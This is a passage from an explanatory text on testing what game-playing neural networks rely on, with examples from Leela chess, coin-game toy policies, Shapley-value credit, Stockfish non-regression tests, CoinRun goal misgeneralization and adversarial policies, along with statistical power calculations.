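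In the position Lin and colleagues studied most closely, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. White's pawn on g2 plays no part in the checkmate. The researchers compared disabling the pawn feature on g2 with taking the pawn off the board.

| Move | Original position | Pawn feature disabled | Pawn removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
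| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The close match suggests that the feature carries most of the network's information about that pawn in this position. The example also shows that a network can rely on something that doesn't affect which move is best. The checkmate is the best move with or without the pawn, but the network's choice depends heavily on the pawn, and the network plays better when it can't detect the pawn.

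Lin and colleagues say the pawn makes the network overvalue defence, but their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the effect. Disabling the pawn feature made a later feature, related to exchanging queens, 37% less active. But when they pushed that later feature strongly downwards on its own, the probability of checkmate rose by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 for the pawn feature. How the pawn affects the move is still mostly unexplained, and these results come from a single position.

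The same position shows how hard it can be to remove information that several layers carry. The checkmate works because a white bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Lin and colleagues found three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that pass this information from d3 to h7. Cutting that link in all three lowered the probability of the checkmate only from 28.8% to 23.4%. When they subtracted twice each feature's normal contribution, the probability fell to 0.7%. Subtracting twice the contribution reverses it instead of just removing it, so the drop shows that the network responds to these features, but it may partly be a response to activations that never occur in normal play.

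### When later layers compensate

Ablating a component may also have little effect because later layers make up for the loss. This *compensation* happens while the network processes the same position, without retraining.

A network playing the coin game could keep a running total. An early component adds the arrow's value, and a later one adds whatever is needed to bring the total to the lamp's value. Normally the arrow already gives the right total, so the later component adds 0. If a researcher disables the early component, the later one adds the full +1 or −1, and the network still wins every game. Policy S also wins every game when the arrow's contribution is zero, but it does not compensate, because the lamp's contribution does not change.

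A researcher can tell these cases apart by recording what the later components contribute in the intact network, then repeating the ablation with those contributions held at their recorded values. The imagined network's total becomes 0, so it guesses and wins only 50% of its games, while Policy S still wins 100%. Without this step, both ablations give the same null result. Disabling both signals together would also show that the network uses them, but not whether one compensates for the other.

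The main evidence for compensation comes from language models, where McGrath and colleagues described it in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. Later work co-written by Neel Nanda found several mechanisms behind it. One is *copy suppression*, in which an attention head lowers the probability of repeating an earlier word when previous layers predict that word. If an ablation weakens that prediction, the head suppresses it less, which offsets part of the ablation's effect. In one narrow task, copy suppression explained 39% of the compensation.

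The closest evidence from games comes from Othello-GPT. When Li and colleagues edited a disc at one layer, the next layers partly restored the original board, so they had to repeat the edit at each layer up to the last. The activations for earlier moves still contained the unedited history, from which later layers could work out the disc's original colour. Elazar and colleagues found similar recovery in language models, where later layers restored part of a property that had been removed from the activations. Both results show that a network can restore deleted information, but not that a component changes its contribution to make up for a disabled one.

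The CoinRun and Leela results don't settle the matter either. All information in the CoinRun network passes through the edited layer, so the network's remaining ability to avoid saws must come from other activations in that layer, which may have contributed just as much before the edit. Cutting the three bishop links in Leela had a weak effect, perhaps because other features always carried the same information or because later layers began to contribute more. Repeating the cut with the later layers' contributions held fixed would help show which explanation is right.

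## Features that can replace one another

Even when no later layer compensates, an ablation can have no effect because another feature already supplies the same information. Policy S in the coin game is an exact case of this *redundancy*. Zeroing either signal alone leaves its win rate at 100%, but zeroing both lowers it to 50%, so removing one signal at a time doesn't reveal that either matters.

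### How overlaps arise in board games

Redundancy is easier to test for if we know which features are likely to overlap. *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2023) sorts such overlaps by cause. The programs in the paper evaluate each possible move by small patterns around it, such as "this move completes or breaks a line of five black pieces". Each pattern has a weight, and a move's score is the sum of the weights of the patterns that match it. Training starts with simple patterns and combines them into more complex ones, so a program ends up with many that overlap.

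These overlaps make the weights hard to interpret. If two patterns always match the same moves, weights of 1 and 1 give the same policy as weights of 2 and 0, or 5 and −3, so neither weight shows how important its pattern is. Overlapping patterns also take time to compute, which leaves less time for search. In *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022) found in tests on 33 games that computing the patterns faster made the programs significantly stronger.

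Some overlaps follow from the patterns' definitions. If a friendly piece stands next to a square, a pattern that requires any piece there also matches, whatever the game. Others follow from a game's rules. In chess, a pawn moves diagonally only to capture, so "diagonal pawn move" and "diagonal pawn move onto an enemy piece" match the same moves, apart from en passant. In Breakthrough, pawns may also move diagonally to empty squares, so the two patterns differ.

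An overlap can also come from how the players play. Strong programs almost always open noughts and crosses in the centre, so patterns that refer to the centre nearly always give the same result on the second player's first turn. This kind of overlap is the most troublesome for an ablation because it depends on the test games. A feature may seem replaceable in games that open in the centre but be necessary against an opponent who opens in a corner.

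To get a smaller set of patterns, Soemers and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate the policies in 43 games. Once a tree uses one of two equivalent patterns, the other adds no information, so the tree can omit it. That makes the tree easier to read, but a pattern's absence from the tree doesn't show that the original policy didn't use it.

### Removing several features, or all but one

The direct test for redundancy is to remove two features together. Let Lᵢ and Lⱼ be the falls in win rate when a researcher removes feature i or feature j alone, and Lᵢⱼ the fall when both are missing. The excess loss is

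E = Lᵢⱼ − Lᵢ − Lⱼ.

A positive E means that each feature can partly replace the other. For Policy S with zeroing, E is 50 − 0 − 0 = 50 percentage points. With independent redrawing, E is 50 − 25 − 25 = 0. A random arrow often contradicts the lamp, so redrawing either signal alone already lowers performance by 25 points. The pair test therefore works best with a replacement value that is neutral for the policy.

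Testing pairs is not always enough. If the coin game had a third signal that always agreed with the other two, and the policy added up all three, removing any pair would leave one signal, and the policy would still win 100% of its games. Testing every group quickly becomes impractical as the groups get larger. Penumbra's 104 input planes form 5,356 pairs and 182,104 groups of three.

Researchers therefore usually group features by meaning, as when Wu removed all of KataGo's Go-specific inputs at once. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares such groups to the string section of an orchestra. The other players can usually cover for one missing violinist, but the performance suffers badly if the whole section is missing. However, removing a whole group, as Wu did, doesn't show which of its features matter.

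The opposite test removes everything, then restores a single feature or group. Restoring either the arrow or the lamp raises S's win rate from 50% to 100%, so either one is *sufficient*, but neither is *necessary*.

This test misses features that are useful only in combination. Suppose we change the coin game so that the arrow and the lamp are independent, and the coin lies on the right when they agree and on the left when they differ. Policy M multiplies the two values, answers "right" if the product is positive and "left" if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero. M wins every game with both signals and half with only one, so restoring either signal alone has no effect. Removing one signal at a time would show that M depends on both.

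### The Shapley value

Both of the simple tests can fail on the same features. Beechey and colleagues describe a parliament of 100 members in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has two. Any two parties have a majority, so a law that all three support still passes when one withdraws, and no party can pass a law alone. Removing one party and keeping only one party would therefore both suggest that no party has any influence.

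The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members, considers every combination of members. If the parties join a vote one at a time in random order, the second to join always turns a losing vote into a winning one. Each party comes second in a third of the possible orders, so each receives a third of the credit, even though C has only two seats.

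For a policy, let w(K) be the win rate when it receives only the features in the set K and replacement values for the rest. The credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [k! (n − k − 1)! / n!] · [w(K with i) − w(K)],

where the sum runs over every set K that leaves out i, k is the number of features in K, and n is the total number of features. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in K come before i.

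Take S with zeroing and leave out the clock, which S ignores. The win rates are 50% with neither signal, 100% with either one and 100% with both. If the arrow comes first, it raises the win rate by 50 points. If it comes second, it adds nothing. Each order has a weight of ½, so

φ(arrow) = ½(100 − 50) + ½(100 − 100) = 25,

and the lamp also receives 25. Together they account for the full 50 points between guessing and perfect play.

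With independent redrawing, the win rates are 50%, 75%, 75% and 100%. Each signal adds 25 points whether it comes first or second, so the Shapley values are again 25 and 25. This agreement is reassuring, but Policy M's signals also receive 25 each, so Shapley values alone cannot distinguish this policy from Policy M.

| Policy and replacement | Win rate with neither | With one | With both | Loss from removing one | Gain from restoring one alone | Credit for each |
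|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, zeroing | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| S, independent redrawing | 50% | 75% | 100% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| M, zeroing | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50 | 0 | 25 |

With two features, the Shapley value is the average of the loss and the gain in the table. It reveals redundant features that single removal misses, but it doesn't show whether the two features replace each other, add up, or work only together. To show that, researchers also need to report the win rate for each combination.

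A feature's credit also depends on how many copies of it the encoding contains. If a third signal always agrees with the other two and the policy adds up all three, each signal's credit under zeroing falls from 25 points to 16.7. A feature with a low Shapley value may therefore be unimportant, or it may be one of many copies of something important. Treating all the copies as one feature in the formula avoids this problem and gives them a joint credit of 50 points.

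Shapley values have a mathematical justification. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions:

- the credits add up to the whole difference between having all the features and having none
- features that always contribute equally get equal credit
- a feature that never contributes gets none
- when two games are added together, so are the credits.

### Credit for a signal the policy never reads

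One objection to this method comes from policy A, which reads only the arrow. With zeroing or independent redrawing, A wins 50% of games with neither signal or with the lamp alone, and 100% with the arrow alone or with both signals. The method therefore gives the arrow 50 points and the lamp none, as we would expect.

Fitted redrawing uses the lamp to restore the missing arrow, so A also wins 100% of games with the lamp alone. Its win rate is now 50% with neither feature and 100% with either or both, so the arrow and the lamp receive 25 points each, although A never reads the lamp.

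One reply is that these credits describe the information available to the player, not which features the policy uses to compute its moves. Anyone who sees only the lamp can predict every move A makes, so the lamp is as informative about A's play as the arrow is. Beechey and colleagues quote a description of such values as reflecting the model's dependence on information "rather than its algebraic dependence".

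Janzing and colleagues give the other reply in defence of independent redrawing. They argue that the credits should describe the function the network computes, so the lamp should get none. Beechey and colleagues also cite Sundararajan and Najmi for this view.

Shapley's four conditions can't settle the dispute. They require zero credit for a feature that never changes w, but w depends on the replacement values. Under fitted redrawing, restoring the lamp raises w from 50% to 100%, so the lamp contributes by that measure. Its 25 points are misleading as a measure of how much the policy relies on the lamp, but reasonable if a researcher wants to know which facts about the position would let an observer predict the move.

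Beechey and colleagues illustrate the effect of this choice with the vehicle that follows road signs. It turns right at the first junction, where the sign shows an arrow and a distance. If we assume it turns at random when the arrow is hidden, the arrow gets all of the 0.5 credit for the turn. If we assume it can also recognise the junction by the distance, the arrow and the distance get 0.25 each. The vehicle makes the same turn in both cases, so the difference in credit comes entirely from what we assume it would do with a feature missing.

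### Reducing the cost

With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations. Beechey and colleagues calculated the Shapley sum exactly for Minesweeper on a 4×4 board, which has 16 features, 65,536 combinations and about 175,000 states. They describe this as close to the feasible limit. In one position, several opened squares helped locate the first mine, but only one square's number determined where the second mine was. That square received the most credit, as we would expect for a clue with no substitute.

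Penumbra's 104 planes can be ablated in about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. Grouping the inputs leaves far fewer combinations. Leela's 112 planes, for example, fall into eight kinds, such as castling rights and past positions, which have only 256 combinations. Researchers can also sample random orders of ablation and average the results, but to explain individual moves they have to repeat the sampling for every position.

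In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) propose FastSVERL, a method that learns the credits instead. It trains two additional networks to explain a policy's moves.

The first network receives a position with some features hidden and predicts the original policy's move probabilities. A special value marks the hidden features, which works because this network, unlike the original policy, is trained on inputs containing that value. Many positions look the same once some features are hidden, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the policy's move probabilities over those positions. A single network therefore learns to approximate the result of fitted redrawing for every combination of hidden features.

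The second network takes a position and a move and outputs the credits for all the features at once. At each training step, the program picks a random set K and adjusts the credits to reduce

[p(K) − p(∅) − Σ φᵢ]².

Here p(K) is the first network's probability for the move when it is given only the features in K, p(∅) is the probability when it is given none, and the sum runs over the features in K. At the end, the program adds the same amount to every credit so that the credits sum to the correct total.

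Policy S with zeroing shows why this works, using win rates in place of probabilities. The only sets to consider are the arrow alone and the lamp alone, and each raises the win rate by 50 points. The unadjusted credits therefore add up to 100. The correct total is 50, so the correction subtracts 25 from each credit, which leaves the exact Shapley values.

Explaining the return requires a third network, which estimates how much reward the policy would earn if it lost the features in one state only. Beechey and Şimşek tested this version on a small form of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error of all three networks fell below 0.01. Errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate.

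They then trained the two networks that explain moves on much larger forms of Mastermind.

| Features | States (at least) | Updates for the first network | Updates for the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The number of combinations grew about 4,000-fold from the first row to the last, but the training needed hardly changed. This is good evidence that the method remains practical as combinations multiply. It doesn't show that the credits the method assigns are right, because nobody can calculate the exact values for these games, and the second network's error measures only how well it matches the first network.

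One example suggests caution in treating low credits as a sign of redundancy. In a game with a four-letter code made of As, Bs and Cs, the credits for the first guess, AACA, were close to zero. Beechey and Şimşek call this guess redundant because guesses two to four already show that the code contains three Cs and one B. But the clues for those three guesses fit both CCCB and CCBC, and only the clues for the first guess rule out CCBC. The policy then chose CCCB, the right answer. It may have inferred from its own later guesses that the third letter was C, since a good player who knew it was not C would have guessed differently. The low credits could also be an approximation error.

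Beechey and Şimşek also tried leaving out the first network. For each random set K, the program picks one real position that matches the current one on the features in K and uses the policy's probability there. A single position gives a noisy value, but the noise averages out over training. In the eight-feature game, the method halved the total training time and was as accurate as training with exact values. It may be harder to use in chess, where such matches are rare.

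### Disabling transistors in a games console

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with the brain, so they have tested the same methods on artificial systems that play or run games. They call damage to one part a *lesion* and infer the part's function from what the animal or patient can no longer do. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied this reasoning to a simulated MOS 6502, a processor almost identical to the one in the Atari console. The processor is not a learned policy, but engineers know exactly how it works, so the conclusions can be checked.

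The simulation ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording forced each of the 3,510 transistors to stay switched on, one at a time, and checked whether the console still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail to start | 200 |
| One game fails to start | 186 |
| No effect | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

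The 186 transistors whose removal stopped only one game perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore consider it "grossly misleading" to call them "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Pitfall transistors". Removing each one stopped only one game because only that game happened to need its operation before the first frame.

The 1,565 lesions without effect are just as hard to interpret, because single lesions can't distinguish between several possible explanations. Some of these transistors may have a substitute. Others may do nothing until play begins, and this test never reached that point. Forcing a transistor on would also have no effect if it was already on throughout the start-up, just as zeroing an input that is already zero changes nothing.

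### A second lesion that repairs the first

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single lesions with Shapley values in a network that plays Space Invaders. They evolved the network, which has only 19 nodes and 51 connections, by repeatedly altering and recombining the best-scoring networks. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people, so it had learned something but still played weakly.

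They first disabled every node and every connection separately, with 512 trials of 16 games for each. To estimate the Shapley values, they drew 1,000 random orders of the nodes and 1,000 of the connections, and measured how the score changed as they disabled each part along with others. This required about 70,000 combinations of disabled parts. The results for three parts show how the methods differed.

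| Part | Removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Node 0 | Almost no effect | Highest of all nodes |
| Connection from node 0 to itself | Largest loss of any connection | Highest of all connections |
| Connection from node −4 to node 0 | Almost no effect | Strongly negative |

The first two rows seem contradictory, because removing node 0 also removes its connection to itself. Node 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Node −4 raises node 0's activity, and node 0's connection to itself lowers it. Without that connection, node 0 becomes too active and the player stands still until the aliens shoot it. If the connection from node −4 is also missing, nothing raises node 0's activity, and the score recovers.

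Neuroscientists call this pattern the *Sprague effect*, in which a second brain lesion restores an ability that the first one destroyed. It is the reverse of redundancy, where removing one feature at a time understates how much the features matter. Here, removing the self-connection alone makes it look essential, although the network needs it only to cancel another connection. Removing both would show that the player can do without them.

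Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave a biased ranking and missed node 0. Whether this is a fault depends partly on what the ranking is for, because the otherwise intact network plays about as well without node 0. When nodes are removed in a random order, on average nine of the other 18 are already missing when node 0 is removed, so its Shapley value mostly reflects the play of badly damaged networks. Such networks are as far from normal operation as the impossible inputs that cause problems in permutation tests. The Shapley values were still useful because they drew attention to the connection from node −4, which had seemed unimportant in single lesions.

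The experiment covers one tiny network, the best of 32 that the procedure produced. Evolution gave it a roundabout solution, adding a connection to cancel a harmful input instead of deleting the input. Fakhar and Hilgetag leave open how common such arrangements are in larger networks. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) has since extended this way of dividing credit to the units of deep networks.

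## How much a null result shows

An ablation can also show no effect because the researcher played too few games to detect one. Suppose a policy wins 52 of 100 games with a feature and 48 of 100 without it. The difference is not statistically significant, because two equally strong policies would often differ by this much by chance. But if removing the feature lowered the policy's true win rate by 10 percentage points, about one such test in five would still show a gap of 4 points or less.

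### Stating a bound

A more useful report gives the range of true effects that fit the data. For win rates p₁ and p₂, each from n games, the 95% interval for the loss is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

In the example, the estimated loss in score is 4 ± 14 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 18. Near an even score, a loss of 18 points is more than 120 Elo. With 10,000 games for each version, the margin would shrink to ±1.4 points.

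The formula fails when an ablation leaves the chosen move the same in all n positions tested. The true share of changed moves could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that share a sample of n positions would contain no changes about 5% of the time. For 1,000 positions, the limit is 0.3%.

Whether a bound is tight enough depends on the smallest effect that would matter, and the researcher should choose this margin m before seeing the results. A designer who wants to drop an input plane to save computing time might accept a loss of 2 points. The researcher can then run an *equivalence test* by checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −m and +m. If it does, the data rule out both a loss of m or more and a gain of m or more, each at the 5% level. If only a loss would matter, the researcher can leave out the test for a gain.

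In AlphaDefect, Chen and colleagues found no measurable difference between the control and the branch trained without practice fights. The 90% interval for the change in win rate runs from about −2.4 to +4.0 points. The two branches are therefore equivalent within a margin of 5 points, but the data don't establish equivalence within 3 points.

### How Stockfish decides what to remove

The developers of the chess engine Stockfish need such a bound whenever they simplify its code. They accept a simplification without proof that it makes the engine stronger, but they don't want it to make the engine weaker. *Creating my first test*, a guide for contributors, requires a *non-regression test* for every simplification that changes how the engine plays, even if it affects only one line of code.

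The testing system plays the simplified program against the current one and keeps comparing two hypotheses about the Elo difference. One is that the simplification costs 1.75 points, and the other is that it gains 0.25. As the results come in, the system updates

L = ln [P(results | +0.25) / P(results | −1.75)]

and stops when L reaches 2.94 (a pass) or −2.94 (a fail). The limit is ln(0.95/0.05), so a change that really costs 1.75 points passes about 5% of the time, and one that really gains 0.25 fails about 5% of the time. This is a *sequential* test, because the results determine how many games it takes.

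According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the bounds use "normalized Elo" rather than ordinary Elo. Normalized Elo measures the advantage relative to how much the results vary, which makes the expected length of a test independent of the share of draws and the choice of openings.

Bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 are still in use. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) reproduces the record of a simplification from 24 August 2026 that passed with these bounds after 41,504 fast games, and again after 111,234 slower ones.

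A change that slightly weakens play can still pass. By the standard approximation for such tests, a change with no effect passes one test about 90% of the time, and a change that loses 0.75 normalised points passes half the time. An earlier simplification, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026), passed its fast test after 517,472 games, with 133,271 wins and 133,575 losses. It lost 304 more games than it won, but the results still fitted a gain of 0.25 normalised points much better than a loss of 1.75. The estimated change in ordinary Elo was about −0.2, with a rough 95% interval from −0.7 to +0.3. The simplification then passed two slower tests, in which it won slightly more games than it lost.

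Small losses can add up if developers accept many such changes, so the bounds are a compromise between strength and simplicity. Few projects could run enough games to use bounds this tight. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* suggests −5 and 0 for programs in the top 200, and −10 and 0 for lower-ranked programs.

A researcher can test a learned policy in the same way, by playing the ablated version against the intact one. The test stops early when the effect is large, which saves many games, but it measures strength against only one opponent.

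### How many games a test needs

For a test with a fixed number of games, the researcher can calculate the number in advance. *Power* is the chance that the test detects an effect of a given size if it exists. For 80% power at the 5% level, each version has to play about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

games, where d is the difference in win rate. With win rates near one half and no draws, this gives the following numbers.

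| Difference in win rate | Approximate Elo | Games per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 390 |
| 5 points | 35 | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 14 | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 7 | 39,200 |
| 0.6 points | 4 | 109,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. Showing equivalence takes about as many games as detecting a difference. If the true effect is zero, each version needs about 10,700 games for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points.

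The last row is important for features that matter only in rare situations. Suppose a feature changes the win rate by 30 points, but only in the 2% of games that reach a certain kind of endgame. Its average effect is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points, so a test on ordinary games needs about 109,000 games per version. If the researcher starts every game from such an endgame, 40 to 45 games per version are enough. Even if the endgames have to arise in normal play, about 2,200 ordinary games per version will produce that many.

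The researcher has to select the games by something the ablation can't affect, such as the starting position. Selecting games in which the ablated policy later made a mistake would produce an apparent effect even if the feature were useless. A full report gives both the 30 points and the 2%, because readers would think the feature negligible if they saw only the average, or vital if they saw only the 30 points.

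Counting decisions instead of games does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier *Slay the Spire 2* policy that made 7% of its decisions in the third-act boss fight but suffered 59% of its losses there. A random sample of its decisions would mostly come from parts of the game that it usually survives.

### Paired games and repeated training

Some of the variation between games comes from luck, such as the draw of cards. If the intact and ablated policies play the same seeds, much of this luck cancels out. When games are scored as wins or losses, only the seeds that exactly one policy wins show a difference between them. If the intact policy alone wins b of n seeds and the ablated one alone wins c, the estimated drop in win rate is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n when the drop is small. The estimate is therefore more precise when the policies disagree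 on fewer seeds.

Pairing therefore helps more when the two versions play more alike. Judging by the published intervals, pairing gave AlphaDefect's comparison of training with and without practice fights the precision of about 30% more seeds. The two networks soon make different choices, after which the same seed no longer produces the same game. Another AlphaDefect comparison tested one network with and without search in the last two fights. The two runs were identical until those fights, and pairing gave the precision of nearly four times as many seeds.

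Researchers can pair chess games by playing each opening twice with the colours swapped, which largely cancels out any advantage the opening gives to one side. In Stockfish's test of 517,472 games, the variance of the pairs' results was about half what it would have been if the games had been independent, so the same precision took about half as many games.

Neither more games nor better pairing removes the variation between training runs. If a researcher trains each version k times and every trained policy plays n games, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

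2[σ²(runs)/k + σ²(games)/(kn)],

where σ²(runs) is the variance in true strength between runs and σ²(games) is the variance of a single result. More games reduce only the second term.

For example, suppose the win rates of identically trained policies have a standard deviation of 3 points. Detecting a training value of 5 points with 80% power then takes about seven runs per version, and detecting 2 points takes about 37, however many games each policy plays. Penumbra's retrainings used one run per plane, and their noisy results show why this calculation matters. Win rates can also vary within a single run. Chen and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between checkpoints of their network for the Defect, another character, after its progress had levelled off.

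Even a play-time ablation needs several training runs to support a conclusion about policies trained this way, not just the one tested.

### When the feature never varies: the coin in CoinRun

Even a very large sample can't reveal reliance on a feature that hardly varies in the test. A clear example comes from CoinRun, the platform game in which researchers blinded a network to saws. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, and the agents learned to reach it reliably.

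When the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent's success doesn't show whether it looks for the coin or just runs to the end. Redrawing the coin's position from other training levels wouldn't help, because the coin is at the end of those levels too. A researcher who hid the coin in these levels and saw no effect might conclude that its position doesn't matter to the game.

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin from the end of the level to a random reachable point. The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. The coin's position now mattered a lot in the game, but the agents mostly failed to use it.

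The success rate alone would have hidden this, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, 3.63 points more than a baseline agent, which collected it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, 59.13% would look like moderate reliance on the coin. The paper suggests that the difference may simply be due to the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

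Langosco and colleagues calculated a similar baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents hit the coin more often than this, even when it was at the end of every training level. The agents may therefore have responded to the coin a little, so "mostly ignored" is a safer description than "did not use".

Varying the coin's position in training changed what the agents learned. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the levels made them much better at finding it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere. On the original levels, such an agent and one that only runs to the end may both succeed almost every time, although only the first relies on the coin.

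Before running an ablation, a researcher should check how often the feature varies across the test positions while the other features stay similar. If it almost never does, the researcher has to construct new positions where it does.

### When the opponent decides whether a feature matters

In two-player games, a feature's effect can depend on the opponent. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied contests between simulated humanoid robots, including one in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by self-play and could observe the position of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues then kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker, called an *adversary*, to beat it. The adversary never stood up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

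To find out why, they hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the opponent's observed position with a constant, typical starting position. Each pairing played 1,000 games.

| Opponent | Runner's wins, opponent visible | Runner's wins, opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 53% | 22% |
| Adversary | 14% | 99% |

When the opponent was hidden, the runner did 31 points worse against the normal blocker and 85 points better against the adversary. Both effects are far too large to be chance. But if about 27% of the test games had been against the adversary and the rest against the normal blocker, the effects would have averaged to zero, even though the runner relies heavily on seeing the opponent.

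An unfamiliar opponent alone does not explain the runner's falls. Opponents that moved at random or not at all were also unlike anything in its training, but they won less than 1% of games in this contest. The 99% result also shows that the runner could still run well with the constant input. The 31-point loss is harder to interpret because some of it may come from false information. The input showed the blocker at its starting position even when the blocker was close enough to collide with the runner.

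Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in their other contests, but it was clearest in this one, and they had only one trained runner for it. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later experiment that used a simpler game with few inputs, five separately trained policies, and three adversaries for each policy. In one typical failure, the adversary loitered around a corner and the trained policy froze. This suggests that harmful responses to an opponent's position are not limited to humanoid robots.

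A researcher who tests a policy only against its earlier versions may miss opponents against which the feature matters. A stronger test is to train one new opponent against the intact policy and another against the ablated one. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary in about eight hours on four processor cores, using less than 3% of the training steps that the original policies had needed.

### Tests that are too easy, too hard or too early

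A test also becomes insensitive when the policy nearly always wins or nearly always loses. Near an even score, a loss of 14 Elo lowers the win rate by 2 percentage points. If the policy wins 99% of its games, the same loss lowers its win rate by less than 0.1 points, and detecting it takes well over 200,000 games per version instead of 9,800. To make the test more sensitive, the researcher can choose stronger opponents or harder starting positions, or handicap the policy, until it wins about half its games.

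A null result shows little when the policy rarely wins. After its first 0.14 billion decisions, the Ironclad network in AlphaDefect won only 0.5% of its runs, or about five in 1,000. Even if removing a feature eliminated all five wins, a paired test on 1,000 runs would give a p-value of 0.06, which isn't significant at the 5% level. A researcher could instead measure how far the runs get, but that measure would miss a feature that matters only against the final bosses.

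Early in training, a null result can correctly show that the policy doesn't use a feature, even though the feature matters in the game. A chess policy that regularly loses its queen gains little from learning when the opponent may claim a draw by repetition. Removing the move history may have no effect on this policy but a large effect on a stronger version of it. The researcher should therefore repeat the ablation at several checkpoints and report the policy's strength at each.

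### Positive controls

A *positive control* is a feature already known to matter, which the researcher removes to confirm that the test can detect a real effect. The test should use the same code, positions and opponents for the control as for the feature under study. If removing the control also shows no effect, the test is faulty or too insensitive, and its null result is little evidence that the other feature doesn't matter. For example, the program may blank a copy of the input while the network still receives the original.

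Langosco and colleagues' test of a CoinRun agent's value network includes a positive control, although they don't call it one. They compared the network's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin had no significant effect at any stage, but the estimates were much higher near the end of the level. The measurement could therefore detect a feature that the network uses, which makes the null result for the coin more convincing.

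The conclusion applies only to the value network. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the value network gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The policy and value networks had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a control that works for one does not validate a test of the other.

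A positive control also needs an effect small enough to show that the test can detect small losses. AlphaDefect won no runs without identities, which confirms that the ablation reached the network and that the test could detect a total collapse, but doesn't show that 1,000 seeds could reveal a loss of 2 points.

A researcher can create a control with a smaller effect by hiding the important feature in only some of the games. If removing it lowers performance by 30 points, hiding it in one game out of 15, chosen at random, lowers performance by 2 points on average. The researcher can then repeat the test several times and count how often it detects this loss. The two versions should play separate games for this check. On paired seeds, they could play identically wherever the feature is visible, which would make the test seem more sensitive than it is for an ablation that changes every game.

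A *negative control* checks for the opposite error. The researcher runs the same procedure but overwrites the feature with its own value, which should change nothing. If the win rate falls anyway, the procedure itself is lowering it, perhaps by slowing the program down.

The control should also resemble the feature under study. Removing the queens from a chess policy's input gives little evidence about whether the test could detect reliance on castling rights, which matter in far fewer positions. For castling rights, a better control would be another rare feature with a known effect, such as en passant in endgames where the capture decides the result. The control also needs to have no substitute among the other inputs, because redundancy could hide its effect too.
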